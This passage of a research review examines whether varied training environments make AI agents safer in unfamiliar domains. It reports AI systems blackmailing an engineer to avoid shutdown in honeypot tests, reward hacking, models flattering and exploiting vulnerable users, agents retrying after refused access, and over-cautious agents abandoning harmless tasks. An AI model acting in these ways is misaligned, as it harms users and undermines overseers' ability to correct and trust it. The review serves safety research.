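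On 50 new scenarios from the same pipeline, the share of safe actions rose from 12–27% to 62–76%, depending on the model. On 50 scenarios that Zhou and colleagues derived from ToolEmu's tasks, it rose from 20–36% to 58–78%. They kept the test scenarios separate from the training data but don't report holding out any toolkits. GPT-4o judged actions in both training and testing, so the agents may have partly learned what GPT-4o considers safe.

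A third test used 32 risky cases that annotators found by running terminal commands on real systems. The share of safe actions rose by 25 to 31 percentage points. These cases didn't come from the pipeline, but the terminal is one of the toolkits it uses to generate scenarios.

### Did any of the studies vary the range of environments?

None of the four teams compared an agent trained in a few environments with one trained in many. The comparisons in *AgentDoG 1.5* varied the training method and data filtering but kept the tools and domains the same. Three of the studies did vary the range of threats. Mou and colleagues compared three attack wrappers with six and found a difference of only 1.5 points.

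Sha and colleagues trained some agents only against malicious users and others against malicious tools as well. For the 14B model, adding malicious tools to the training cut the attack success rate on InjecAgent from 51.4% to 3.0%. But the model's score on Agent-SafetyBench, which tests threats from users, fell from 88.8 to 43.5, and the 7B model's fell from 69.9 to 50.1. Training against a second type of threat seems to have weakened protection against the first, at least on that benchmark.

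Zhou and colleagues left two of their ten types of harm out of training and tested agents on those two. The agents still improved by 28% over untrained ones and were on average only 2.3% to 3.6% behind agents trained on all ten. This suggests that agents can learn to avoid some harms without seeing examples of them. The gap is hard to interpret because one scenario is worth 2 points even in a full test set of 50. The agents may also have used the same toolkits while training on the other eight harms, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave with unfamiliar tools.

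## Which kinds of variety in training help?

Developers can vary safety training without building new environments by keeping the same harmful requests and changing what surrounds them, such as the available tools or the developer's instructions. This takes far less work than adding a domain, and an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that it helps a little. Studies of task skill give more detailed results, though they don't measure safety. They found that training on one kind of variation helped mostly with that kind and only partly with others.

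### Adding tools that the model never needs

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the base model underlying Claude Sonnet 4 on several mixes of environments meant to teach harmlessness. The model had already gone through a round of supervised learning.

The simplest environments covered many topics, but in nearly all of them a user made a harmful request or tried to talk the model out of its rules, with only a short system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or none at all. For the more varied mixes, the researchers added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of these environments, leaving the user's messages unchanged. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request was supposedly acceptable. The tools were never useful for the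 task, and the model was always talking to a human user, so it got no practice at acting alone.

The tests were three honeypot evaluations, constructed scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. In the blackmail scenario, the agent handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could threaten to expose him. The other two give the agent a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

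Honeypot scores improved faster when the mix included the augmented environments. Kutasov and colleagues call this improvement "small but significant" when presenting the experiment, but they write in the introduction that training in these environments "substantially reduced agentic misalignment". Both statements could be true if the first compares the varied mix with the simple one and the second compares the model before and after training. They report the result only in a chart without numbers, so the size of either effect is uncertain. Faster improvement also doesn't guarantee a safer final model, because the simple mix might catch up with more training.

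Unlike the studies of generated environments, this experiment compared narrower training with more varied training. The user requests were the same in every mix, so the benefit can't have come from a wider range of harmful requests. But the augmented environments differed from the simple ones in more than variety:

- They looked more like the honeypots, which also involve tools and detailed instructions.
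- They were probably harder, since some system prompts argued for giving in to the user.

Kutasov and colleagues point out that the training was still quite unlike the honeypots, because the model never had to use a tool or act without a user. This makes resemblance between the two a weaker explanation but doesn't rule it out. Kutasov and colleagues also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it isn't clear which helped.

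### Why training on conversations was not enough

Most of the data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use. Such data had worked for models used mainly for chat, but the Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in honeypot tests.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, other training might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with habits from pretraining, its first training on large amounts of text. They favour the third. In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was not named Claude, though it also misbehaved often when it was. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as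 a fictional AI might. If so, the unused tools may have helped by teaching the model that its usual standards still apply when tools are present. The benefit would then have come from covering a new format without adding a new domain.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), apparently supports the same conclusion. It examined reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that reward hacking in that study led to wider misbehaviour in both safety tests and realistic agentic tasks, and that more diverse safety training was one of several remedies that worked. The 2026 paper also says the Anthropic study is hard to reproduce because it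 used closed models and gave limited training details.

Kutasov and colleagues also claim more broadly that many kinds of diverse safety data improve generalisation. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Adding about 12,000 fictional stories about AI characters with good judgement and emotional balance cut misbehaviour in the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But the stories added about 30 million tokens, or word fragments, to the training data. In related experiments, blackmail kept falling as the collection of documents grew to 350 million tokens, so part of the benefit may have come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

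The quality of the examples also mattered a great deal, so two equally varied training sets can have very different effects. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the honeypots, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they used new responses to the same sort of scenario, in which the AI was more likely to reason about its ethics and values. Training on a much smaller set of ethical-advice conversations reduced it by as much.

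### Varying names, labels and errors

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of surface variation. It uses domain randomisation, a method from robotics in which developers vary a simulator's textures, friction and lighting so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range a robot has practised. For a language-model agent, the researchers varied the text of the task and its tools. Their tests measure whether the agent makes the correct tool call, not whether it avoids harm.

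The benchmark starts from 199 short tool-use problems and disturbs them in 22 ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Wording:** typing errors in the request, or paraphrased requests and tool descriptions.
- **Decoy tools:** an extra tool with the same name as the right one or a similar function.
- **Misleading labels:** names and descriptions that make a worse tool look cheaper or faster.
- **Runtime errors:** a timeout, a refused login or another failure after the first call.

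An existing recipe, ToolRL, trains a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 4,000 clean problems. The new version, ToolRL-DR, replaces them with almost the same number of disturbed problems and changes nothing else. The disturbances come from the first three groups, so runtime errors are new to the model at test time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figures for the four groups are calculated from the gaps the researchers report.

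| Training | Clean problems | Wording | Decoy tools | Misleading labels | Runtime errors (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| ToolRL, clean problems | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL-DR, disturbed problems | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

The two training sets were almost the same size, so the difference between the last two rows reflects their content. Training on disturbed problems helped most with misleading labels and made no difference with decoy tools, even though the training included them.

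Runtime errors test whether the training transfers. Zhou and colleagues report that the gap in accuracy between clean problems and problems with runtime errors was 31.5 points for the model trained on clean problems and 23.1 points for ToolRL-DR, about 27% smaller. But the untrained model's gap was already 23.7 points, so ToolRL-DR mostly avoided the widening that came with training on clean problems. Its accuracy on runtime errors was 41.2%, nearly 9 points above the clean-trained model's but only about 4 above the untrained model's.

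A second experiment held out misleading labels instead. The model trained only on disturbed wording and decoy tools, and its accuracy on misleading labels was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after clean training. When the training set also included misleading labels but was no larger, accuracy reached 30.3%. The share of the improvement that the model achieved without practising on this kind of disturbance was

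(23.0 − 18.8) / (30.3 − 18.8) = 4.2 / 11.5 = 37%.

These gains aren't evidence of greater safety, and some could even reduce it. For runtime errors, the benchmark gives full credit to an agent that tries again with the right tool and none to one that gives up. Zhou and colleagues think ToolRL-DR did better because it had become more persistent. Failures in which the agent made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. One of the simulated errors is a refusal of access. An agent that keeps trying after such a refusal may complete more tasks, but it may also access something it isn't permitted to.

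Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested surface variation with imitation training. Their agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, learned to answer map queries and solve simple calculation problems in a synthetic sandbox. Disturbed trajectories made up 30% of the varied training sets and came in three kinds. The first had rewritten tool names and documentation. The second contained unexpected feedback, such as a message that a tool was obsolete, followed by the right correction. In the third, a tool failed with no alternative available, and the agent had to stop.

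The researchers then tested each trained agent on four changes to the sandbox. The first three columns show the change in accuracy from the undisturbed sandbox, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the agent correctly declined an impossible task.

| Training | Familiar tool now forbidden | Message to switch tools | Order of steps reversed | Impossible tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
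| Clean examples only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Rewritten names only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each kind of disturbance mainly repaired the kind of failure it most resembled, but rewritten names also helped when the steps came in a different order. Lv and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar names make the model read what each tool does instead of relying on its label.

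Of these results, the one on declining impossible tasks is the closest to safety, because an agent that doesn't decline will often make up an answer. It also depended the most on the kind of training. Practice with fatal errors taught the agent to stop almost every time, but practice with unexpected feedback, which also involves things going wrong, had almost no effect on stopping. The agent trained on all three disturbances lost less than 10 points on the other tests, so it hadn't learned to decline everything.

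All four tests took place in the sandbox where the agent had trained, so the results concern new conditions in a familiar domain. Lv and colleagues also built a test that moves an agent from address queries to medical registration, but they didn't use it to evaluate the disturbed training.

### Are some training domains better than others?

Developers can also choose training domains based on what an agent has to do in them. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model in one domain at a time and tested it in the others. The domains were WebShop (a simulated online store), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (a virtual laboratory). Again, the measure was task success.

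The researchers ranked the training domains by how well the resulting agents did in each held-out domain, then added up each training domain's ranks. A training domain whose agent came first in all three of its held-out domains would score 3, the best possible result. They compared these scores with two properties of the training domains. The first was how rich the information in each state was, estimated by the state's length in characters. The second was planning complexity, estimated by the average number of steps in a run, with failed runs counted as 50 steps.

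| Training domain | State length (characters) | Average steps | Gain in own domain (points) | Ranking score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that longer states and more steps in the training environment are both associated with better performance in other environments. SciWorld and Sokoban have fairly long states and need many steps, whereas WebShop needs fewer steps and ALFWorld has much shorter states.

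With only four domains, however, the statistical evidence is weak. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For four items, it is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10.

The squared differences add up to 6 for state length and 4 for planning, which gives correlations of 0.4 and 0.6. If the properties had nothing to do with transfer, all 24 possible orders of the four domains would be equally likely. Nine of them (38%) give a correlation of at least 0.4, and five (21%) give one of at least 0.6. Even a perfect match would have a two-sided p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also looked for these properties after seeing which domains did best, which makes a chance match more likely. They describe the evidence as "indicative rather than conclusive".

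The ranking also doesn't show how large the differences were. In SciWorld, the agent trained on WebShop succeeded 13.8% of the time and the one trained on Sokoban 13.0%, a 0.8-point difference that counts as a full rank. More importantly, all the agents in the table got worse in every held-out domain, so a good ranking score means only that an agent declined less than the others.

The size of the gain in the training domain can't fully explain how much agents lose in other domains. ALFWorld produced by far the largest gain in its own domain and the worst ranking score, 8 (lower is better). But when Liu and colleagues trained longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points, more than in ALFWorld, the ranking score rose only from 5 to 6.

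Similarity between domains was also a poor guide to how well skills transferred. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, but the agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in SciWorld only 10.0% of the time, less often than the one trained on Sokoban puzzles. If safety transfers the same way, developers can't rely on training in domains that resemble the ones where they plan to release an agent. The experiment didn't measure harmful actions, so this remains a guess.

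### Adding irrelevant details

Liu and colleagues then ran an experiment, which provides better evidence than the correlations. They kept the tasks the same but added irrelevant text to what the agent saw in about half of its training runs. In a household task, for instance, the text might mention a monitor showing a random page from an online store.

The experiment used three training domains and two versions of the starting model, which gave 15 comparisons in held-out domains. The added text raised the success rate in 11, lowered it in 3 and left it unchanged in 1. The average change across all 15 was +2.8 points. The largest gain was 9.8 points, for an agent trained on Sokoban and tested on WebShop. The added text raised its WebShop success rate from 15.0% to 24.8%, still well below the 34.4% it had before the Sokoban training.

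The researchers see this as proof that richer states cause better transfer. But the added text also made the training more varied, because it appeared in only some runs and its content could change. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every run would have shown whether length alone was enough to improve transfer. The distinction between richness and variety may not matter much to a developer who only wants better transfer, since random details are easy to add to an existing environment.

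Early imitation training seems to have helped a model keep its skills in the domains it covered, but made the model more likely to lose skill in the domain it left out. One of the two starting models had first learned by imitating examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. When both models later trained on Sokoban, this model's success rate in WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the other's fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But after training on WebShop, the first model's success rate in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other's barely changed.

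### The role a model is given and the cues it sees

Eshuijs and colleagues instead studied how training in new environments could weaken models' existing safety training. They used reinforcement learning to train 11 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. The three training environments were conversations without tools.

Half of these users were "gameable", meaning they rated responses highly if the responses told them what they wanted to hear. In Therapy Talk, the model acts as a therapist for people with continuing problems such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, it is a general assistant, and users ask whether to start something harmful, such as smoking to lose weight. In Political QA, users want the model to share their opinions. The researchers measured how much more a model encouraged harm, or echoed users' political views, with gameable users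 than with others.

Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in Action Advice (0.81) and Political QA (0.72). The Political QA result is fragile, since leaving out a single model lowered the correlation to as little as 0.12.

The effect of model size changed direction, although the paper's title attributes the change to safety training. The researchers compared models with and without safety training in only one of the three environments, Therapy Talk. Safety training clearly helped there. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did, while safety-trained models close to 7 billion parameters exploited users little or not at all.

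To find out why size had opposite effects, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and more exploitation. Stating that a user was vulnerable had a small, unreliable further effect. The correlation between size and exploitation came close to the one in Therapy Talk only when the researchers also removed differences in writing style, so that a model could no longer spot gameable users by how eagerly they sought approval. Larger models seemed better at responding to explicit warnings, but also at picking up subtle hints and exploiting them.

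The experiment suggests varying the role that the system prompt gives the model and whether signs of risk are stated or only implied, though it didn't test whether more varied safety training would have prevented the exploitation. Kutasov and colleagues varied system prompts in their harmlessness training, but mostly around openly harmful requests. An agent trained only on obvious dangers may not be ready for a user whose vulnerability shows only in how they write.

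## How quickly do the returns from more environments diminish?

Every new environment takes money to build and computing time to train on, so developers need to know when adding more stops being worthwhile. The most direct test would be to train agents for safety on larger and larger sets of environments, then compare them in the same held-out domains. The four studies in this section use parts of this design, but they measure how well models complete tasks, not whether the models avoid harm. Variety usually helped, and in one study it still helped when the set grew from 16 environments to 256. How fast the gains shrank depended on what the researchers added and how much other training data the model had.

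### What diminishing returns look like

A simple formula for diminishing returns is

u(n) = u_min + c·n^(−a),

where u is the unsafe-action rate in held-out domains and n is the number of training environments. The floor, u_min, is the rate that would remain however many environments developers added. The constant c is the part that variety can remove, and a sets how quickly it shrinks.

The table uses invented values: a floor of 8%, c = 32 and a = 0.5.

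| Training environments | Unsafe-action rate | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – |
| 4 | 24% | 16 points |
| 16 | 16% | 8 points |
| 64 | 12% | 4 points |

Each fourfold increase in the number of environments halves the gap between the rate and its floor. The first three extra environments lower the rate by more than 5 points each on average, while the last 48 lower it by less than a tenth of a point each. Lowering the rate from 12% to 10% would take 256 environments in total.

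### From one environment to 256

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest range of environments. These are puzzle generators, not sets of tools. Each is a program that produces one kind of problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, and checks the answers. The researchers wrote 400 by hand and set 50 aside for testing, with 50 problems from each.

They then trained four models, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, on four sets of environments. The smallest set contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and the third added 12 more environments, including finding the shortest path through a network. The largest had 256 environments, including all those in the smaller sets. The training setup was otherwise identical.

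All four models did better on the held-out environments each time the set of training environments grew. The amount of data can't explain this, because even one environment can generate an unlimited number of problems. At 128 problems per step, a model trains on 51,200 problems in 400 steps, whatever the size of the set. With the smallest set, these are all multiplication problems, while with the largest, about 200 come from each environment.

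Zeng and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that narrow training stalled because the problems became too easy. When they trained a model on sorting or multiplication at a fixed, low difficulty, it eventually mastered every problem and had nothing left to learn. In the main experiment, each environment therefore moved to harder problems once the model solved 90% of the hardest ones it currently offered. Without this adjustment, easy problems could have flattened a curve even if more variety would still have helped.

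The scores appear as curves on a chart, so we can't calculate the exact gain from each fourfold increase in environments. The number of environments also goes from 16 straight to 256, with no run at 64, so we can't tell whether the last fourfold increase, from 64 to 256, still helped.

The researchers tested only one set of each size, so the choice of environments could matter as well as the number. Multiplication may be an unusually poor starting point. Larger sets are also more likely to include environments similar to those in the test set, which may explain some of the improvement. For example, the training set of 256 included "CountdownEqual", and the test set included "CountdownClose". Two training environments about spanning trees, a way of connecting all the points in a network, also closely resembled a test environment.

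In a further experiment, Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a dataset of about 136,000 problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks built by other teams rose by 3.37 percentage points after about 1,100 GPU hours. Continued training on the original dataset raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. The new environments differed from the old dataset in adaptive difficulty as well as variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

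Zeng and colleagues consider their results similar to those of Cobbe and colleagues (2020), who trained game-playing agents on procedurally generated levels, which a program creates automatically.

### Adding domains without adding data

*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use real tools and reports their scores in full. In its pipeline, a language model first calls the tools, then writes a question that the results can answer, which guarantees that every training task has a solution. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, then learns to imitate a stronger model's successful runs on these tasks.

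In the main comparison, the researchers kept the training set at 12,000 examples and spread the examples over more domains. The table shows an unweighted average of ten scores from nine benchmarks, calculated from the published results. The untrained model averaged 14.2.

| Training domains | Tools | Average score | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 174 | 21.9 | – |
| Finance and medicine | 263 | 26.7 | 4.8 |
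| Finance, medicine and biology | 324 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| All of these and academic research | 373 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

The second domain provided 60% of the total gain from adding domains. However, returns appear to diminish less sharply when measured by doublings, as the formula suggests. Going from one domain to two added 4.8 points, and going from two to four added 3.2.

Chen and colleagues conclude that varied training data works better than a larger but less varied set, even with a quarter as many examples. They base this on a comparison with agents trained only on web research with two tools. Those agents' average rose from 21.5 with 12,000 examples to 23.7 with 24,000, then fell to 22.7 with 48,000. The comparison is imperfect because the web-research agents began with a different kind of task. Another experiment, in which the researchers added finance examples without adding domains, offers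 a closer comparison.

| | 12,000 examples | 48,000 examples | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance only | 21.9 | 27.0 | 5.1 |
| All four domains | 29.9 | 31.8 | 1.9 |
| **Gain from more domains** | **8.0** | **4.8** | |

Training on 12,000 examples from four domains still gave a higher score than training on 48,000 from finance alone. But quadrupling the finance data helped much more than quadrupling the web-research data, and adding domains helped less when the agent already had plenty of examples.

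The comparison may also underestimate the value of more data, because every agent trained for just 300 steps. If each step used 64 examples, as in the researchers' main training run, each agent would have processed 19,200 examples. An agent with 48,000 available would then have trained on fewer than half of them.

### Which domains gained, and which domains helped

The averages cover tests that varied widely in how new they were to the agent. Two of the benchmarks concern finance and one concerns medicine, so they no longer test held-out domains once the training set includes those subjects. The score on the medical benchmark rose from 38.8 to 47.6 as the number of training domains grew, and more than half of that increase came when medicine was added.

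Software engineering is a better test of transfer because it wasn't one of the four training domains. The score there rose from 10.9 to only 12.5. The largest gains, about 19 points each, were on two tests of general web research. The pipeline had used sample questions from one of these tests, GAIA, as models for its training tasks.

Chen and colleagues then trained agents on every combination of the four domains, adding 12,000 examples with each domain. After imitation training, each agent also went through reinforcement learning. Final scores, this time averaged over six groups of benchmarks, were 25.9 with one domain, 27.8 with two, 31.0 with three and 34.8 with four. The gains grew from 1.9 points to 3.2 and then 3.8, with no sign of diminishing returns. Because the amount of data increased with the number of domains, we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from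 variety.

The choice of domains matters. Scores for agents trained on three domains ranged from 28.5 to 32.9, a spread larger than the average gain from adding a third domain. An agent trained only on finance and medicine scored 29.7, higher than an agent trained on medicine, biology and academic research.

### More tools or more tasks?

*Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) found a much smaller benefit from variety. Its system, RandomWorld, generates tools by choosing types of input and output, such as a film title and a price, and prompting a language model to propose a tool that connects them. When the agent calls the tool, the tool returns a random value of the right type.

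The full training set had 556 tools and 12,000 tasks. The researchers made smaller versions by removing three-quarters of the tools, three-quarters of the tasks or both. When they removed only tools, they generated new tasks with the remaining tools to keep the total at 12,000. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version by reinforcement learning, then tested the model on 276 tasks built from 75 unseen tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

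| | 3,000 tasks | 12,000 tasks | Gain from more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 139 tools | 29.7 | 52.9 | 23.2 |
| 556 tools | 34.8 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| **Gain from more tools** | **5.1** | **0.7** | |

Quadrupling the number of tools produced 14 more correct answers when the agent was trained on 3,000 tasks, but only two more when it was trained on 12,000. Again, variety seemed to matter more when the agent had less training data, although differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

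The table exaggerates the importance of the number of tasks. In the main experiment, the model went through its training tasks once, and the researchers kept the same settings when they used fewer tasks, so a model with a quarter of the tasks got about a quarter of the training. In *DIVE*, all the agents in the main comparisons trained for the same number of steps. This difference could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies about whether quantity or variety matters more.

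Another likely reason is that the extra tools in RandomWorld were less varied than the extra domains in *DIVE*. All the generated tools work in the same way and draw on the same 73 basic data types. After practising with 139 of them, a model may have little to learn from another 417. On two benchmarks from other teams, ToolQA and NESTFUL, the number of tools made almost no difference.

### Spreading practice over four kinds of coding problem

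Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, asked how developers should divide a fixed number of problems. One model practised on 20,000 problems from a single environment, in which it had to write a program that met a description and matched some examples. Another practised on 5,000 problems from each of four environments. These were the original one and three others, in which the model had to:

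- work out what a program would produce from a given input
- find an input that would lead to a given output
- find an input that would make a program fail a test.

The researchers tested both models on coding problems and on mathematics, which neither had been trained on. The model with more varied training did clearly better at mathematics. On the coding problems, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem in one attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. The single-environment model overfitted to easy coding problems at the expense of medium ones, but the model with more varied training did not.

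The results appear as curves without a table of scores, and two sizes aren't enough to reveal diminishing returns. But the results do show why the choice of measure matters. A programmer can run ten attempts and keep one that works, but an agent that deletes the wrong files on its first attempt may not get another, so the single-attempt result is more relevant to safety.

In the same study, increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little further improvement. This is consistent with *RLVE* and *DIVE*, which hold that adding similar problems can stop helping even when different ones would still help.

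### Why a few points can't reveal the floor

A developer could estimate the floor by fitting the formula to results like these, but would need more than three measurements to check whether the formula is right. The formula has three unknowns, so three measurements usually determine the curve exactly. A fourth provides only a weak check, because measurements contain random error.

The next table compares the invented example with a curve that has no floor at all, u(n) = 39·n^(−0.3).

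| Training environments | Floor of 8% | No floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| 16 | 16.0% | 17.0% |
| 64 | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| 1,024 | 9.0% | 4.9% |

The two curves never differ by more than 1.7 percentage points up to 64 environments. If a researcher tested each agent in 200 runs, the standard error (the typical random error) would be between 2 and 4 points, too large to tell the curves apart. Yet with 1,024 environments, one curve predicts almost twice as many unsafe actions as the other. The first curve also implies that variety can never bring the rate below 8%, while the second implies that it could eventually bring the rate close to zero.

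The figures from *DIVE* are just as sensitive. The same type of curve, flipped because the score rises, levels off at about 36 when drawn through the averages for one, two and four domains. If the two-domain average were one point higher, the curve would level off at about 31. If that average were one point lower, the doubling from two to four domains would have helped more than the doubling from one to two, so the curve would have no ceiling.

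Testing more sizes would help, especially large ones, where the curves separate. Researchers would also need to train several agents at each size, each on a different selection of environments. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of one especially useful domain for the effect of having more domains.

### Near-duplicates and false floors

The formula treats all environments as equally different from one another, but a count of environments can include many near-copies. The 256 training environments in *RLVE* include two versions of a logic puzzle called Binario, one of which drops a rule about neighbouring cells, and two environments about Hamiltonian paths, which are routes that visit every point in a network once. ToolHazard's 60 training environments, which Mou and colleagues generated automatically, may also be less varied than 60 equally different environments would be.

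Suppose a developer in the invented example has 16 distinct environments and adds three near-copies of each. The total is now 64, but the agent has encountered hardly anything new, so its unsafe-action rate stays near 16%. Adding 48 environments with new tools and new harms instead could have lowered the rate to 12%. The developer might wrongly conclude that variety has stopped helping and that 16% is the lowest achievable rate.

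RandomWorld's results suggest that counting tools doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues also counted the patterns in which agents combined their tools, such as looking up several facts and then doing a calculation with them. Their full training set covered 153 types of pattern, compared with 65 for the same number of web-research examples. For safety, a more useful count might include the possible kinds of harm and their warning signs.

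### Would safety follow the same curve?

There are good reasons to expect some similarity. Many unsafe actions are ordinary mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong person because the agent misread a tool's instructions. Training that makes agents better at using unfamiliar tools should prevent some of these mistakes. Variety also makes shortcuts less useful. An agent trained in one environment could learn to refuse whenever it sees a particular delete command, but this rule would fail in another environment where an equally dangerous command has a different name.

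An agent can also become more skilled but less safe. In Mou and colleagues' tests, practice without attacks made the smaller model much better at its tasks but more likely to obey injected instructions. If more varied training mainly makes an agent better at following instructions, the agent could keep completing more tasks while becoming less resistant to attacks.

Agents may also need more environments to learn safe behaviour than to learn skills. Almost every task gives an agent some practice at completing tasks, but an environment teaches an agent to avoid a harm only if the harm can occur there and lowers the training score.

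In other cases, fewer environments might be enough for safety. For example, ReDiR's training on file-system tasks alone left little room for improvement against the same kind of attack in other domains.

How quickly the returns diminish probably depends on the type of danger. Most of the benefit could come from the first few environments for attacks that look similar in every domain. The failure rate might stay high in each new domain for harms that depend on domain knowledge, until training includes something similar. Averaging both types could produce a smooth curve that levels off early, even if the remaining failures were concentrated in a few domains where more training would still help.

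## Do the gains come from general caution or from wider coverage?

An agent can become safer in an unfamiliar domain for different reasons, and developers should respond differently to each. If safety training mostly makes the agent less willing to act, it will leave more tasks unfinished, and adding domains may help little more than stronger training in one domain would. If safety depends on practice in the same kind of domain, developers need to cover every domain they plan to serve. If the agent has learned to judge which actions are harmful, a few well-chosen domains might be enough.

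### What each explanation predicts

General caution is a tendency to act less, ask more or stop sooner in every domain, whether or not there is a risk, so it reduces harmless actions as well as harmful ones. Domain coverage is safety that comes from training on the same domain or a very similar one, so its gains shrink as domains become less similar to those in training. Risk discrimination is the ability to tell a harmful action from a similar harmless one. It improves safety in held-out domains without reducing performance on harmless tasks.

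The table uses invented figures. The first three columns give the unsafe-action rate.

| | Training domains | Similar held-out domains | Distant held-out domains | Harmless tasks completed, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| General caution | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Domain coverage | 5% | 20% | 38% | 80% |
| Risk discrimination | 5% | 8% | 10% | 80% |

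The cautious agent halts at random in half of its runs, so it does half as much harm and completes half as many tasks. In similar held-out domains, it has the same unsafe-action rate as the agent with domain coverage, and the two differ only in completion rate. A researcher also has to test distant domains to distinguish domain coverage from risk discrimination.

Real agents probably combine these patterns, and their caution need not be random. For example, an agent might stop whenever it reads a word like "delete". It would complete most harmless tasks and so appear to have good judgement, but it would also stop when a user asked it to delete some temporary files. A fair test therefore needs both ordinary harmless tasks and harmless tasks that look dangerous.

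### Safety at the expense of helpfulness

The clearest sign of general caution comes from Plaut's experiments on ToolEmu, the benchmark of 144 mostly well-meant but risky requests. He used DPO to train four open-weight models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters on pairs drawn from 27 models' attempts at the tasks. Two of those 27 models also scored all the attempts for safety and helpfulness. He trained each agent on one evaluator's scores and tested it with the other evaluator, so it couldn't do well just by learning one evaluator's quirks.

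ToolEmu's original instructions for scoring helpfulness also gave credit for safety, so Plaut removed every reference to safety. The helpfulness and safety scores in the training data were then almost unrelated, with a straight-line relationship accounting for 1% of the variation in either score (R² = 0.01). The scoring method therefore didn't force a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

The table shows average test scores on a scale from 0 to 3, calculated from the published results for all four models and both evaluators. These agents were trained with β = 0.05, the setting that let them move further from their starting point.

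| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Every kind of training that made the agents much safer also made them less helpful, by roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points for each point of safety gained. Across all the trained models, the changes in safety and helpfulness scores fell close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77).

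An agent can be about as safe as the safety-trained agents and far more helpful. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model whose runs were part of the training data, averaged 2.35 for safety and 2.54 for helpfulness on the full set of tasks. Training the smaller models on both scores at once didn't achieve this, possibly because there was too little data. Few runs scored well on both, so there were only about a fifth to a quarter as many training pairs as for safety alone.

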